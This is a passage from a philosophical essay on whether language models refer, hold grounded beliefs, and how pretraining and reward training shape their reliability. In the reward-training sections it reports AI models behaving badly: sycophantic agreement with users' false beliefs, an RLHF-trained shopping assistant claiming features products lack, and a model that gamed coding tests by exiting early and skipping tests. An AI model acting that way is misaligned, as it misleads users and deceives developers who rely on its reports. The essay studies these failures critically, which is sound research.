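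Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the right way, which may require at least a rudimentary intention to use words as the community does. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue for this requirement with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, because they have stopped intending to use the name as others do. A model without intentions would not meet this requirement.

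Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use the screen competently, and most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". This is a convincing case that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably human intentions, so the example doesn't show whether a model has intentions.

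Some positions fall between these two. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names join the human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. Rhee thinks that histories of use leave out how a model selects the right use in context. We judge whether other people refer to Paris by what they do publicly, such as telling it apart from Paris, Texas, and accepting corrections. Rhee credits models with at most a derivative form of reference organised in a similar way.

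Hattangadi and Schoubye also describe a community whose language has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They take this to show that a model isn't responding to meaning. But Putnam's account predicts that internally identical speakers can refer to different things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both could have had the same beliefs about their lakes while using "water" to refer to different liquids.

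If the inherited-reference reply succeeds, it shows that a model's beliefs have content, but not that they have any support. Luke referred to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him was false. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models get around the grounding problem by using text to which people have already given meaning, and that they add nothing to that grounding and can only reduce it, through hallucinations.

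### Grounding through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that grounding requires more than a history of use. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that only one, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The others connect representations to further representations. For example, tying the word "apple" to stored images of apples doesn't explain what makes those images about apples.

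Their account of the link has two conditions. An internal state has to carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and evolution or learning has to have kept the state because it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it isn't *supposed* to, so it can't be mistaken. Natural selection kept some neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges, so they are in error when they fire without an edge.

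Text provides a causal chain from things in the world to a model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only through what others have said and written, and a model's chain is one link longer. For the condition on selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning for accuracy, which favours internal states that help produce true answers. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move. But the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested had recovered just enough of the board to work out the legal moves, so on this account their states might be about only that much of the board.

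If the account is right, a merely pretrained model may have few states with content about the world, and the case for such content is stronger after post-training. But a state can have the function of representing something and still usually misrepresent it. A prey animal that bolts at every rustle may be wrong about predators most of the time, since a false alarm harms it much less than a missed predator. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether its states have content. A model could therefore meet both of their conditions and fail the reliabilist's.

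### Davidson's argument that beliefs are mostly true

Donald Davidson, whose principle of charity Herrmann and Levinstein borrow for their accuracy requirement, argued that beliefs are by nature mostly true. If he is right, settling the content question would also settle the reliability question, because any model that had beliefs would have mostly true ones.

Davidson's argument starts from the task of interpreting a complete stranger. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Davidson's version of the task as working out the stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Charity makes the task possible. If the stranger says "moro" whenever it starts to rain, you can connect the word with rain only by assuming that they usually notice the rain and are talking about it. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter* explains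 that once you have an overall interpretation, you can pick out the occasional false belief.

One objection is that you and the stranger may share your mistakes. *Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification* reports Davidson's reply that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to find most of our beliefs true by the interpreter's own standards. He later regretted appealing to such an interpreter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, which treats another line of thought as more basic. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever causes it. Your belief that there is a bird outside the window is about the bird because the bird caused it. The belief has many causes, but two people who respond to the same bird, and to each other's responses, can settle which one it is about. Davidson called this triangulation. If our simplest beliefs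 are about the things that regularly cause them, they can't be regularly false.

Davidson would not have extended this to a model trained only on text. *Davidson on Turing* reports his view that a computer without the right causal connections to its surroundings has no concepts and so doesn't think. On this view, the model has no beliefs and the content objection succeeds. The paper also argues that Davidson's reasoning is fallacious, because some concepts require such connections but rationality in general doesn't.

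You could drop that requirement and interpret the model charitably, but the vindication would be too easy to get, as it was with Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement. The model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F would still be right about flour, ovens, the days of the week and the number of eggs in a dozen, so most of its beliefs would be true. That doesn't help anyone who wants to know the oven temperature. The guarantee also applies to any interpretable believer, however its beliefs arose, so it doesn't distinguish good training from bad.

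The principle that beliefs are about their causes raises another problem, because the immediate cause of everything in a text-trained model is text. An interpreter could therefore take the state behind the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains as a true belief about what people write. If the interpreter read every state this way, the model would have many true beliefs about text but none about brains.

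A similar case in philosophy is the brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with signals just like the ones normal senses would send. According to content externalism, thoughts get their content partly from the thinker's surroundings, so the same stimulation can go with different thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains. The brain's thoughts might then be true thoughts about the computer, but they would be no use for finding out whether it was raining.

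A defender can answer that text also has causes, and that the interpreter should trace them back past the words to the things people were writing about. This seems right, and it fits the way we interpret Luke, but it gives up the guarantee of reliability. If the model's state is about brains, it is false whenever the writers were wrong about brains, and whether they were usually wrong depends on the text. We can use charity to interpret the model as a reliable believer about text, but if we interpret its beliefs as being about the world, we still have to establish that they are reliable.

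### Checks that other people made

Even if a model's states have content, the evidence objection remains. Gomes and Shyam reply in general terms that humans have no direct access to the world either, and that knowledge about something doesn't need causal contact with it. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge just as well as perception can. Texts contain the results of centuries of observation and experiment, so a model can learn from them. The reply works well against anyone who thinks that knowledge requires personal acquaintance, but it depends on the inputs being knowledge, and web text mixes knowledge with rumour.

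Historians' belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo is very well supported, although no living historian saw the battle. The belief is also sensitive, because if he had won, the letters, orders and treaties would have been different. A model that learned the outcome from the same documents, or from books based on them, inherits that connection to the battle. But historians can go back to the archive to check whether the writer of a memoir was present, or discover that two accounts copy a third. A model cannot do this during pretraining, and Slocum and colleagues found that it may come to believe a false claim even from a document that warns the claim is false.

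Someone blind from birth can know that ripe bananas are yellow and that orange is more like red than like green. Text contains enough information about how colours relate to each other for a language model to learn those relations without seeing any colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours. The model then gave good codes for other colour words.

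A blind person can also check their informants in a way that a text-only model can't. If a friend tells them that the soup is hot and the path is clear, they soon find out whether the friend was right. If so, they can reasonably trust what the friend says about the color of bananas. A text-only model can compare reports only with other reports, which won't expose a mistake that they share.

Text preserves some kinds of fact very well. A table of densities records what happened when people weighed samples of uranium and lead, and if uranium had been lighter, the table would show a lower density. People also record failed predictions. After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. They searched for decades and didn't find it, and general relativity later accounted for the orbit. A model trained on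 that history can correctly answer whether Vulcan exists. It can't observe the world itself, but it benefits from other people's observations wherever somebody recorded the results. Failures are less likely to get into print than successes, so text probably overstates how often predictions succeed.

A model's training text doesn't cover events after the training cutoff, the date when developers stopped collecting it. Suppose a model is right about 95% of company headquarters and 95% of public officeholders at its cutoff, and that each year 2% of the headquarters move and 25% of the offices change hands. Two years later, its beliefs about headquarters will be about 91% accurate (0.95 × 0.98²) and its beliefs about officeholders about 53% (0.95 × 0.75²). The same process formed both sets of beliefs, and the weights haven't changed. But the beliefs are no longer sensitive to the facts, since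 the model would name the same mayor whoever won an election held after the cutoff.

People become less confident in news as it ages. A model could do the same if it knew today's date, its own cutoff, and which facts tend to change. It may not do this by default, since Slocum and colleagues' chat model tended to disbelieve surprising events from after its cutoff. Models also know less about the last months before their cutoff, because people keep writing about events long after they happen.

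Text also omits what nobody bothers to write down, such as how hard you can twist a jar lid before your hand slips, or what is in your fridge. To show how much is missing, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer perceives and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a life would have far more information about the world than a language model has. They treat the difference as one of degree, because this network too would learn only from what people had recorded. Somebody would still have to look to find out whether a path is clear this morning.

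### Search and sight at run time

Developers can let a model look things up while it answers. In March 2025 OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions with one correct answer. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and a version with web search answered 90%. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions, because the test's writers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. The result is still good evidence that many of a model's factual errors come from facts it failed to store, and that reading the right page fixes them.

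Search helps most with obscure and recent facts. The web pages it finds are more testimony, so they don't give the model contact with the things they describe. If nearly every page on a subject repeats a myth, a search will return the myth. A model that searches is more like a historian who can revisit the archive, and its answers are only as good as its judgement of the pages it finds.

Images differ from text because the scene, not a writer, determines most of what they contain. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues gave five leading models doctored pictures, such as an animal with an extra leg or a version of the three-striped Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. The models counted correctly in the ordinary versions but were right only 17% of the time on average in the doctored ones, where they typically gave the usual number. Although the pictures showed the correct number,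 the models answered from what they had learned about animals and logos. Later models may count better, but the experiment shows that an input channel doesn't make a belief sensitive unless the model relies on that channel.

This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model with a camera must still have been trained in a way that favoured states that track the objects shown in its images. They see a more promising case in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, movements and the results of those movements. If such a model misjudges where a cup is, its gripper misses the cup.

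## What reward training does to the link with truth

Post-training can correct a language model, much as missing a cup corrects a robot that reaches for it, but only if an answer's score depends on the facts the answer is about. Developers get scores from human judges, answer keys, and automatic checks such as running a program, and these sources vary greatly in how closely their scores follow the facts.

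### How a reward changes a model

In reward training, developers give the model a question, sample several answers and score each one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers slightly more probable and low-scoring ones slightly less. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point.

If this worked perfectly, each answer's probability would follow a simple rule:

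new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β·r).

Here r is the answer's reward, β measures how strongly the reward changes the model's probabilities, and "∝" means that you rescale the results so they add up to 1. Take a model that has learned from its text to give a myth with probability 0.7 and the truth with probability 0.3. Suppose the truth earns a reward of 1 and the myth earns 0, with β = 2. The truth's weight is multiplied by 7.39, which raises it to 2.22 against the myth's 0.7, so the model ends up giving the truth 76% of the time. If the raters believe the myth and reward it instead, the same starting model ends up giving the truth only 5% of the time.

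Training under this rule can only multiply the probabilities that the starting model gives to answers. An answer the starting model never gives can't be rewarded, so pretraining limits which answers any reward can make more likely.

### Human approval and agreement

Raters usually compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer one answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training a language model with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

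Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Some of the answers the model might give agree with the user and others correct the mistake. Training raises the share that agree exactly when

average of e^(β·r) over agreeing answers > average of e^(β·r) over correcting answers,

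where each average weights answers by how often the starting model gives them. The table applies this to a model that agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training. To keep the sums simple, all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement after gentle training (β = 1) | Agreement after hard training (β = 10) |
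|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.2 | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 23% | 65% |

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. If raters slightly prefer answers that correct them, the model can learn to correct them consistently, so training on human approval doesn't necessarily work against the truth.

The size of the change also depends on how sure the model was beforehand. A model that agreed with the false belief 1% of the time would agree with it only 7% of the time after hard training with the 55% raters. On this account, sycophancy should mostly affect questions on which the model was already unsure, which are also the ones where a user is most likely to need help.

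When rewards vary within each group, hard training can reverse the effect of gentle training, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming, get 4. Correcting answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.4. With β = 0.1, the model's agreement falls from 20% to 19%, which a developer checking early in training would see as an improvement, but with β = 1 it rises to 37%.

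Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will be more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who asked the questions than on ratings from independent raters, since users with a misconception would then be rating the replies to it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it would matter for any developer who trains on chatbot users' ratings of the replies they receive.

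Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a mistaken view to each (such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others. So these reward models favoured the truth more often than not, though exceptions were common. However, the researchers had instructed the model to write the agreeing answers, and a model without that instruction might agree more subtly or less often.

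Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward of every agreeing answer to cancel its advantage, which would be 0.2 in the table's last row. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they haven't tried it in training. Even if it worked perfectly, the model would still agree with the false belief 20% of the time, as it did before.

Sycophancy is common in deployed systems. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical queries. In 14.7% of cases the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

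*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a milder interpretation. Its experiments added wrong suggestions to factual questions, and models were more likely to adopt a suggestion when the question described its source as more accurate, as a sensible person would be. Factual sycophancy would then be a case of giving the user's opinion too much weight as evidence. That is still a fault, but a process that overweights testimony can track the truth fairly well, while one that produces whatever wins approval tracks it only by luck. The two accounts are compatible, since a reward for agreement could make the model give the user's opinion so much weight.

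Rewarding agreement might also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions that came with a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to half a point more for sounding certain. Sahoo then measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

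| Model | Average calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| After training on correct answers to trivia questions | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| After training to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The calibration error rose by 0.006, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo suggests that 750 steps of training were too few and that the model was resistant to it. In two of three sampled cases, the model had corrected the planted answer before training began, which suggests that earlier post-training had taught it to. The test questions also contained no planted answers. A model could learn to give in to users and still answer neutral questions as before, so the experiment shows little about the model's confidence under pressure from a user.

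### Right-or-wrong grading

When training grades answers against a key, a rater's opinion no longer affects the reward. A model that repeats a myth loses the point even if everyone finds the myth convincing, so this grading can move a model away from the most common answer in its training text and towards the correct one. Pretraining alone does not encourage this shift. People still write the key, though, and training will teach any mistakes it contains.

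Rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also affects its confidence. Suppose it is choosing between two answers, and the one it favours is right 70% of the time in similar cases. If it gives that answer 70% of the time, it will be right 58% of the time. It gets the most reward by always giving that answer, which raises its accuracy to 70% but leaves no doubt in its probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

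OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this expectation. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since GPT-4's post-training also used human ratings.

Kalai and colleagues, who proved that even a well-trained base model should be expected to state some falsehoods, also explain why post-training hasn't removed them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer scores higher on average by guessing. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could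 still be less than the score for a fair answer with an invented detail.

Developers use these tests to compare models, and not necessarily as rewards in training. But they choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, so the scoring affects the result even when it isn't the reward. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it answered nearly every question and got over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

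They propose telling the model how its answers will be marked, and making a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which it should answer. A correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average comes to 4q − 3.

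| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests such rules on open models, uses the correct figure of 3.)

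The change of scoring can reverse which of two models looks better, even if they have the same credences and differ only in when they turn a credence into a claim. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, each model has a 90% chance of being right on 60 and a 20% chance on the other 40. A model that answers everything gets, on average, 62 right and 38 wrong. One that answers only the 60 it is likely to get right gets 54 right and 6 wrong. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first model wins by 62 points to 54. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores −52 and the second 36.

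Stating the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to make current models answer accordingly. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA together with the marking rule. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The researchers then had each model answer twice and counted the question as declined whenever the model judged its two answers inconsistent. This improved every model's score at every penalty when the rule was stated, but it lowered accuracy under ordinary marking with no stated rule, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

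*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same reluctance when it asked models how confident they were and then varied the penalty for an error. The models kept answering wrongly even when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, adds that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. A badly calibrated model could follow the rule perfectly and still state many falsehoods.

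### Training on the penalty and on stated confidence

An earlier team used the penalty as the reward when training a single model with randomly varied targets, but the model did not respond to the targets. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a detail of the usual training method. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong, rewards of 1 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 1 and −9. The training therefore erased the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, except in the rare groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

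They dropped the division and shrank the rewards for high targets so that very large penalties wouldn't destabilise the training. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. When they raised the stated reliability target from 0.1 to 0.9, the model declined to answer about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. The model had learned to adjust to the target, which its predecessors had not, but its accuracy was still about nine points short of 90%.

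Developers can also train a model to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards an answer together with a stated probability q according to

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer with q = 1 earns the full point, and a wrong answer with q = 1 loses one. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while saying "70%" earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, which is the most it can earn with that answer. In general, an honest report earns the square of the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer.

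The choice of penalty matters because some penalties can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than an honest attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains how this could happen with a logarithmic penalty, which pretraining uses. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it reports that confidence, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it gets 0. Its stated confidence would be perfectly accurate, but its answer would be useless. The squared penalty avoids this problem because the average reward for an honest report is never below zero.

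When He and colleagues compared their method with this one, the two were about equally well calibrated in the small model, and theirs was less often overconfident in a larger one. Both methods still depend on the answer key, but the results show that the loss of calibration under reward comes from the kind of reward, and that developers can reduce it.

### Checks, and ways around them

Some rewards need neither raters nor an answer key. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, a program either produces the right output or doesn't, and a forecast either comes true or doesn't. If the facts had been different, the reward would have been different too. This link to the facts is especially clear when a forecast concerns an event after the training text ends, because the model can't have copied the outcome from anyone. The squared penalty works here too. If the model gives an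 event a 70% chance, it loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Training needs a great many outcomes because even a sensible 90% forecast fails one time in ten.

When a check determines the reward, the model is rewarded for exactly what the check tests, which may be less than the developers intended. In 2025 OpenAI described a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to collect the reward without solving them. It ended programs early with the code that signals success, before all the tests had run, and made the testing software skip tests. Shapira and colleagues call a checkable reward misspecified if it favours bad answers, since a correct checker should tell good answers from bad ones. This correctly locates the fault in the reward, but it doesn't help a developer who hasn't noticed the gap between what the check tests and what they intended.

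To game the check by skipping the tests, the model had to be right about how the testing software worked, so the reward reinforced accurate representations of the software. It gave no support to the implied claim that the program worked. This history may therefore support the model's beliefs about the software, while its report that "all tests passed" loses support.

The gap between reward and truth is wider when the checker is a language model. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests, including one for mathematics, use a model to decide whether an answer matches the key, and that these graders sometimes accept wrong answers that sound convincing. A proof checker isn't swayed by how an answer sounds, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what a person meant to prove. If someone translates a question into formal language incorrectly, the checker will still certify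 a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What the model says and what it registers as true

When training for approval makes a model endorse a falsehood, its internal state may or may not have changed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with an imaginary shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's instructions state that the cheapest product has the feature, state that it lacks it, or leave this open. The table shows how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction.

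| What the instructions state | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers were much happier after the training and gave more than 80% of replies the top rating, but the assistant's claims became much less reliable. Suppose half of all products have the feature and the assistant always knows which. Before the training, it would claim the feature for 87.5% of products that had it and 11.8% of those that didn't, so its claims would be right 88% of the time. Afterwards, those rates would be 97.8% and 67.9%, and its claims would be right 59% of the time, which is little better than chance.

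Liang and colleagues measured what the model registered as true by asking it a separate multiple-choice question about each product and recording the probability it gave to each option. They computed an index that is 0 when the model's claims follow these probabilities closely and 1 when the two are unrelated. An honest mistake scores low, because the false claim still matches the belief. The index rose by about 0.29 after reward training. They conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting what it registered, rather than become much more confused about the products.

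This is striking evidence, but it comes from two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and a training target that is about as bad for honesty as one could choose. The facts were also in the assistant's instructions, so the experiment tests information the models had just been given, not what they learned in pretraining. Multiple-choice answers are outputs too, so the experiment compares the models' statements to customers with their answers to test questions, not with a direct measure of their beliefs.

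Probes give more direct evidence about the internal state. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions in two families of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Post-training hardly changed the truth direction, the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In the Llama family, a probe built from the base model's activations separated true from false statements in the assistant's activations with 81–99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a probe built from the assistant itself. Pushing the assistant's activations along the base model's truth direction also flipped its "true" and "false" answers about as well as its own direction did. The assistant therefore still used the direction that pretraining had produced, at least when asked directly about simple facts.

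Reward training could move a claim along the direction without changing the direction itself. The tests used statements such as which country a city is in, where raters would have no reason to prefer a false answer. A claim that raters consistently preferred to hear might have shifted more.

Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing Darwin barely changed how a model scored Victorian mistakes, also tried a more intensive form of character training. They trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method closely related to RLHF, and then on self-descriptions written in character. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the character's false beliefs moved 0.124 toward true on the scale from false to true, compared with 0.05 for the simpler role-play. The model also defended those beliefs against a challenge 62% of the time, up from 14%. The result is only suggestive, because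 nobody has separated the effect of the preferred answers from that of the self-descriptions, but it counts against the view that reward changes only what a model says and not what it believes.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) raises the related objection that post-training can't be a detachable filter over an untouched core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. It does change those weights, but changing a weight doesn't change everything that depends on it, and the probes suggest that much of the core survives.

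Two further findings are consistent with a gap between what a model reasons and what it says. The study of sycophancy's effects on users cites work that traced sycophantic answers to the last layers of the network, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a recurring "trace-output gap", in which a model wrote out reasoning that correctly disputed the user's hint about cause and effect, then gave the user's answer anyway. Requiring the final answer to follow from the written reasoning reduced such errors without retraining, which would be hard to explain if the model had simply come to believe the user.

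Post-training can also make a model too skeptical, and habitual doubt is no more responsive to the facts than habitual agreement. Chang reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims of association, probably because training had made it too wary.

### Which rewards support the vindicating argument

The fourth step of the vindicating argument assumes that raters and automatic tests favour correct answers. Whether raters do so depends on what they can check. A rater who can look up a date will reward the right one. When raters cannot check an answer, the objection from distorting reward applies, and hard optimisation can turn a slight preference for pleasing answers into a strong habit in the model.

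Most of the evidence suggests that training for human approval weakens the link with truth more for a model's assertions than for its beliefs. A debunking argument based on RLHF is therefore strong against what an assistant tells a user who has just stated an opinion, but weaker against what a probe finds inside the model. This is little help to users, who see only the assertion, though they may be able to elicit the underlying belief by asking a neutral question or asking again in a new conversation.

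Right-or-wrong grading strengthens the argument for trusting a model's answers but weakens the argument for trusting its confidence in them. Penalizing errors can repair some of this damage, but experiments by He and colleagues show that the repair depends on details unrelated to truth, such as whether the training program divides by a standard deviation.

Checked reward gives the argument its best support. Pretraining resembles memory in Goldman's theory, and so does RLHF when the raters know no more than the writers did. Checked reward is more like perception in that a failed program or forecast provides new evidence, which can correct an error found in every training document.

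This training is limited to what developers can check, such as proofs, programs and events that resolve soon. It doesn't directly cover the date of a treaty, the effects of a diet over thirty years, or anything else that can't be checked quickly. Training on checkable problems might make a model more careful about the rest. The improved refusals on tests of general knowledge are some evidence of this, but weak evidence, because that training included general-knowledge questions. Developers also combine all these rewards in one model, so an assistant that learned to write proofs from a checker may have learned to make reassuring remarks about diet from people who liked the tone.

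## How to judge the whole process without assuming the answer

An assistant may have learned to write proofs from a proof checker's feedback, learned dates in pretraining, and picked up its reassuring tone from raters. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer has to choose which of these parts of training to judge, and then judge it without assuming the answer is right.

### Which process produced the answer

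Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a minor Victorian botanist was born, and it correctly replies 12 March 1841. One biographical dictionary gives the date and a few dozen websites have copied the entry, but hardly anything else has been written about her. The reply is an output of pretraining, the recall of a documented fact, and something close to a guess about an obscure person. We can't use process reliabilism to judge whether the reply is justified until we pick one of these descriptions.

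Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) introduces it with Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and her process belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of vision and of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. Because the window is solid, it is also a case of identifying a tree's species from behind a solid obstruction, which sounds like an unreliable type.

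Conee and Feldman complain that philosophers often judge a belief after describing the process that produced it in only one way. This complaint applies to many verdicts on language models, including Hila's view that models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people established. That view is about models in general, so it doesn't settle whether a model's belief about the botanist's birthday is justified. The vindicating argument has the same gap, because it concludes that a trained model's factual beliefs are "in general" justified.

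Results from 2026, some of which came up earlier in other connections, show how far the verdict can move.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Best of 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law | 90.5% |
| Four leading models on SimpleQA, when an error cost 3 points and declining cost nothing | Under 75% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini on SimpleQA, answering nearly everything | Under 25% |

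The middle figure follows from the scores Kalai and colleagues reported. A right answer earned 1 point and all four models finished below zero, so each gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. The comparison exaggerates the difference between subjects, because the models differ, a multiple-choice test rewards guessing, and SimpleQA is hard by design. Even so, the figures fall on both sides of the reliability needed for justification, which is presumably well above one half according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008).

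Calibration also varies with how the process is described, since base models are well calibrated on trivia but underconfident when they work through school mathematics step by step.

### Judging domain by domain

It seems sensible to judge each kind of question separately. Conee and Feldman's example of a hasty glance shows why. A glance can justify you in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has a certain number of leaves. "Recall from pretraining" is as mixed a type of process as "glancing". Suppose a model is right about 95% of well-documented facts and 30% of obscure ones, and nine in ten questions are about well-documented facts. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, and if we judged the model as a whole, we would treat its claims about obscure botanists as that reliable.

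It is hard to know where to stop dividing. You could narrow the class from birthdays to botanists' birthdays, then to those of botanists with one dictionary entry, and finally to this botanist on this occasion. The process is then 100% reliable if the date is right and 0% reliable if it is wrong, so every true belief counts as justified, including lucky guesses.

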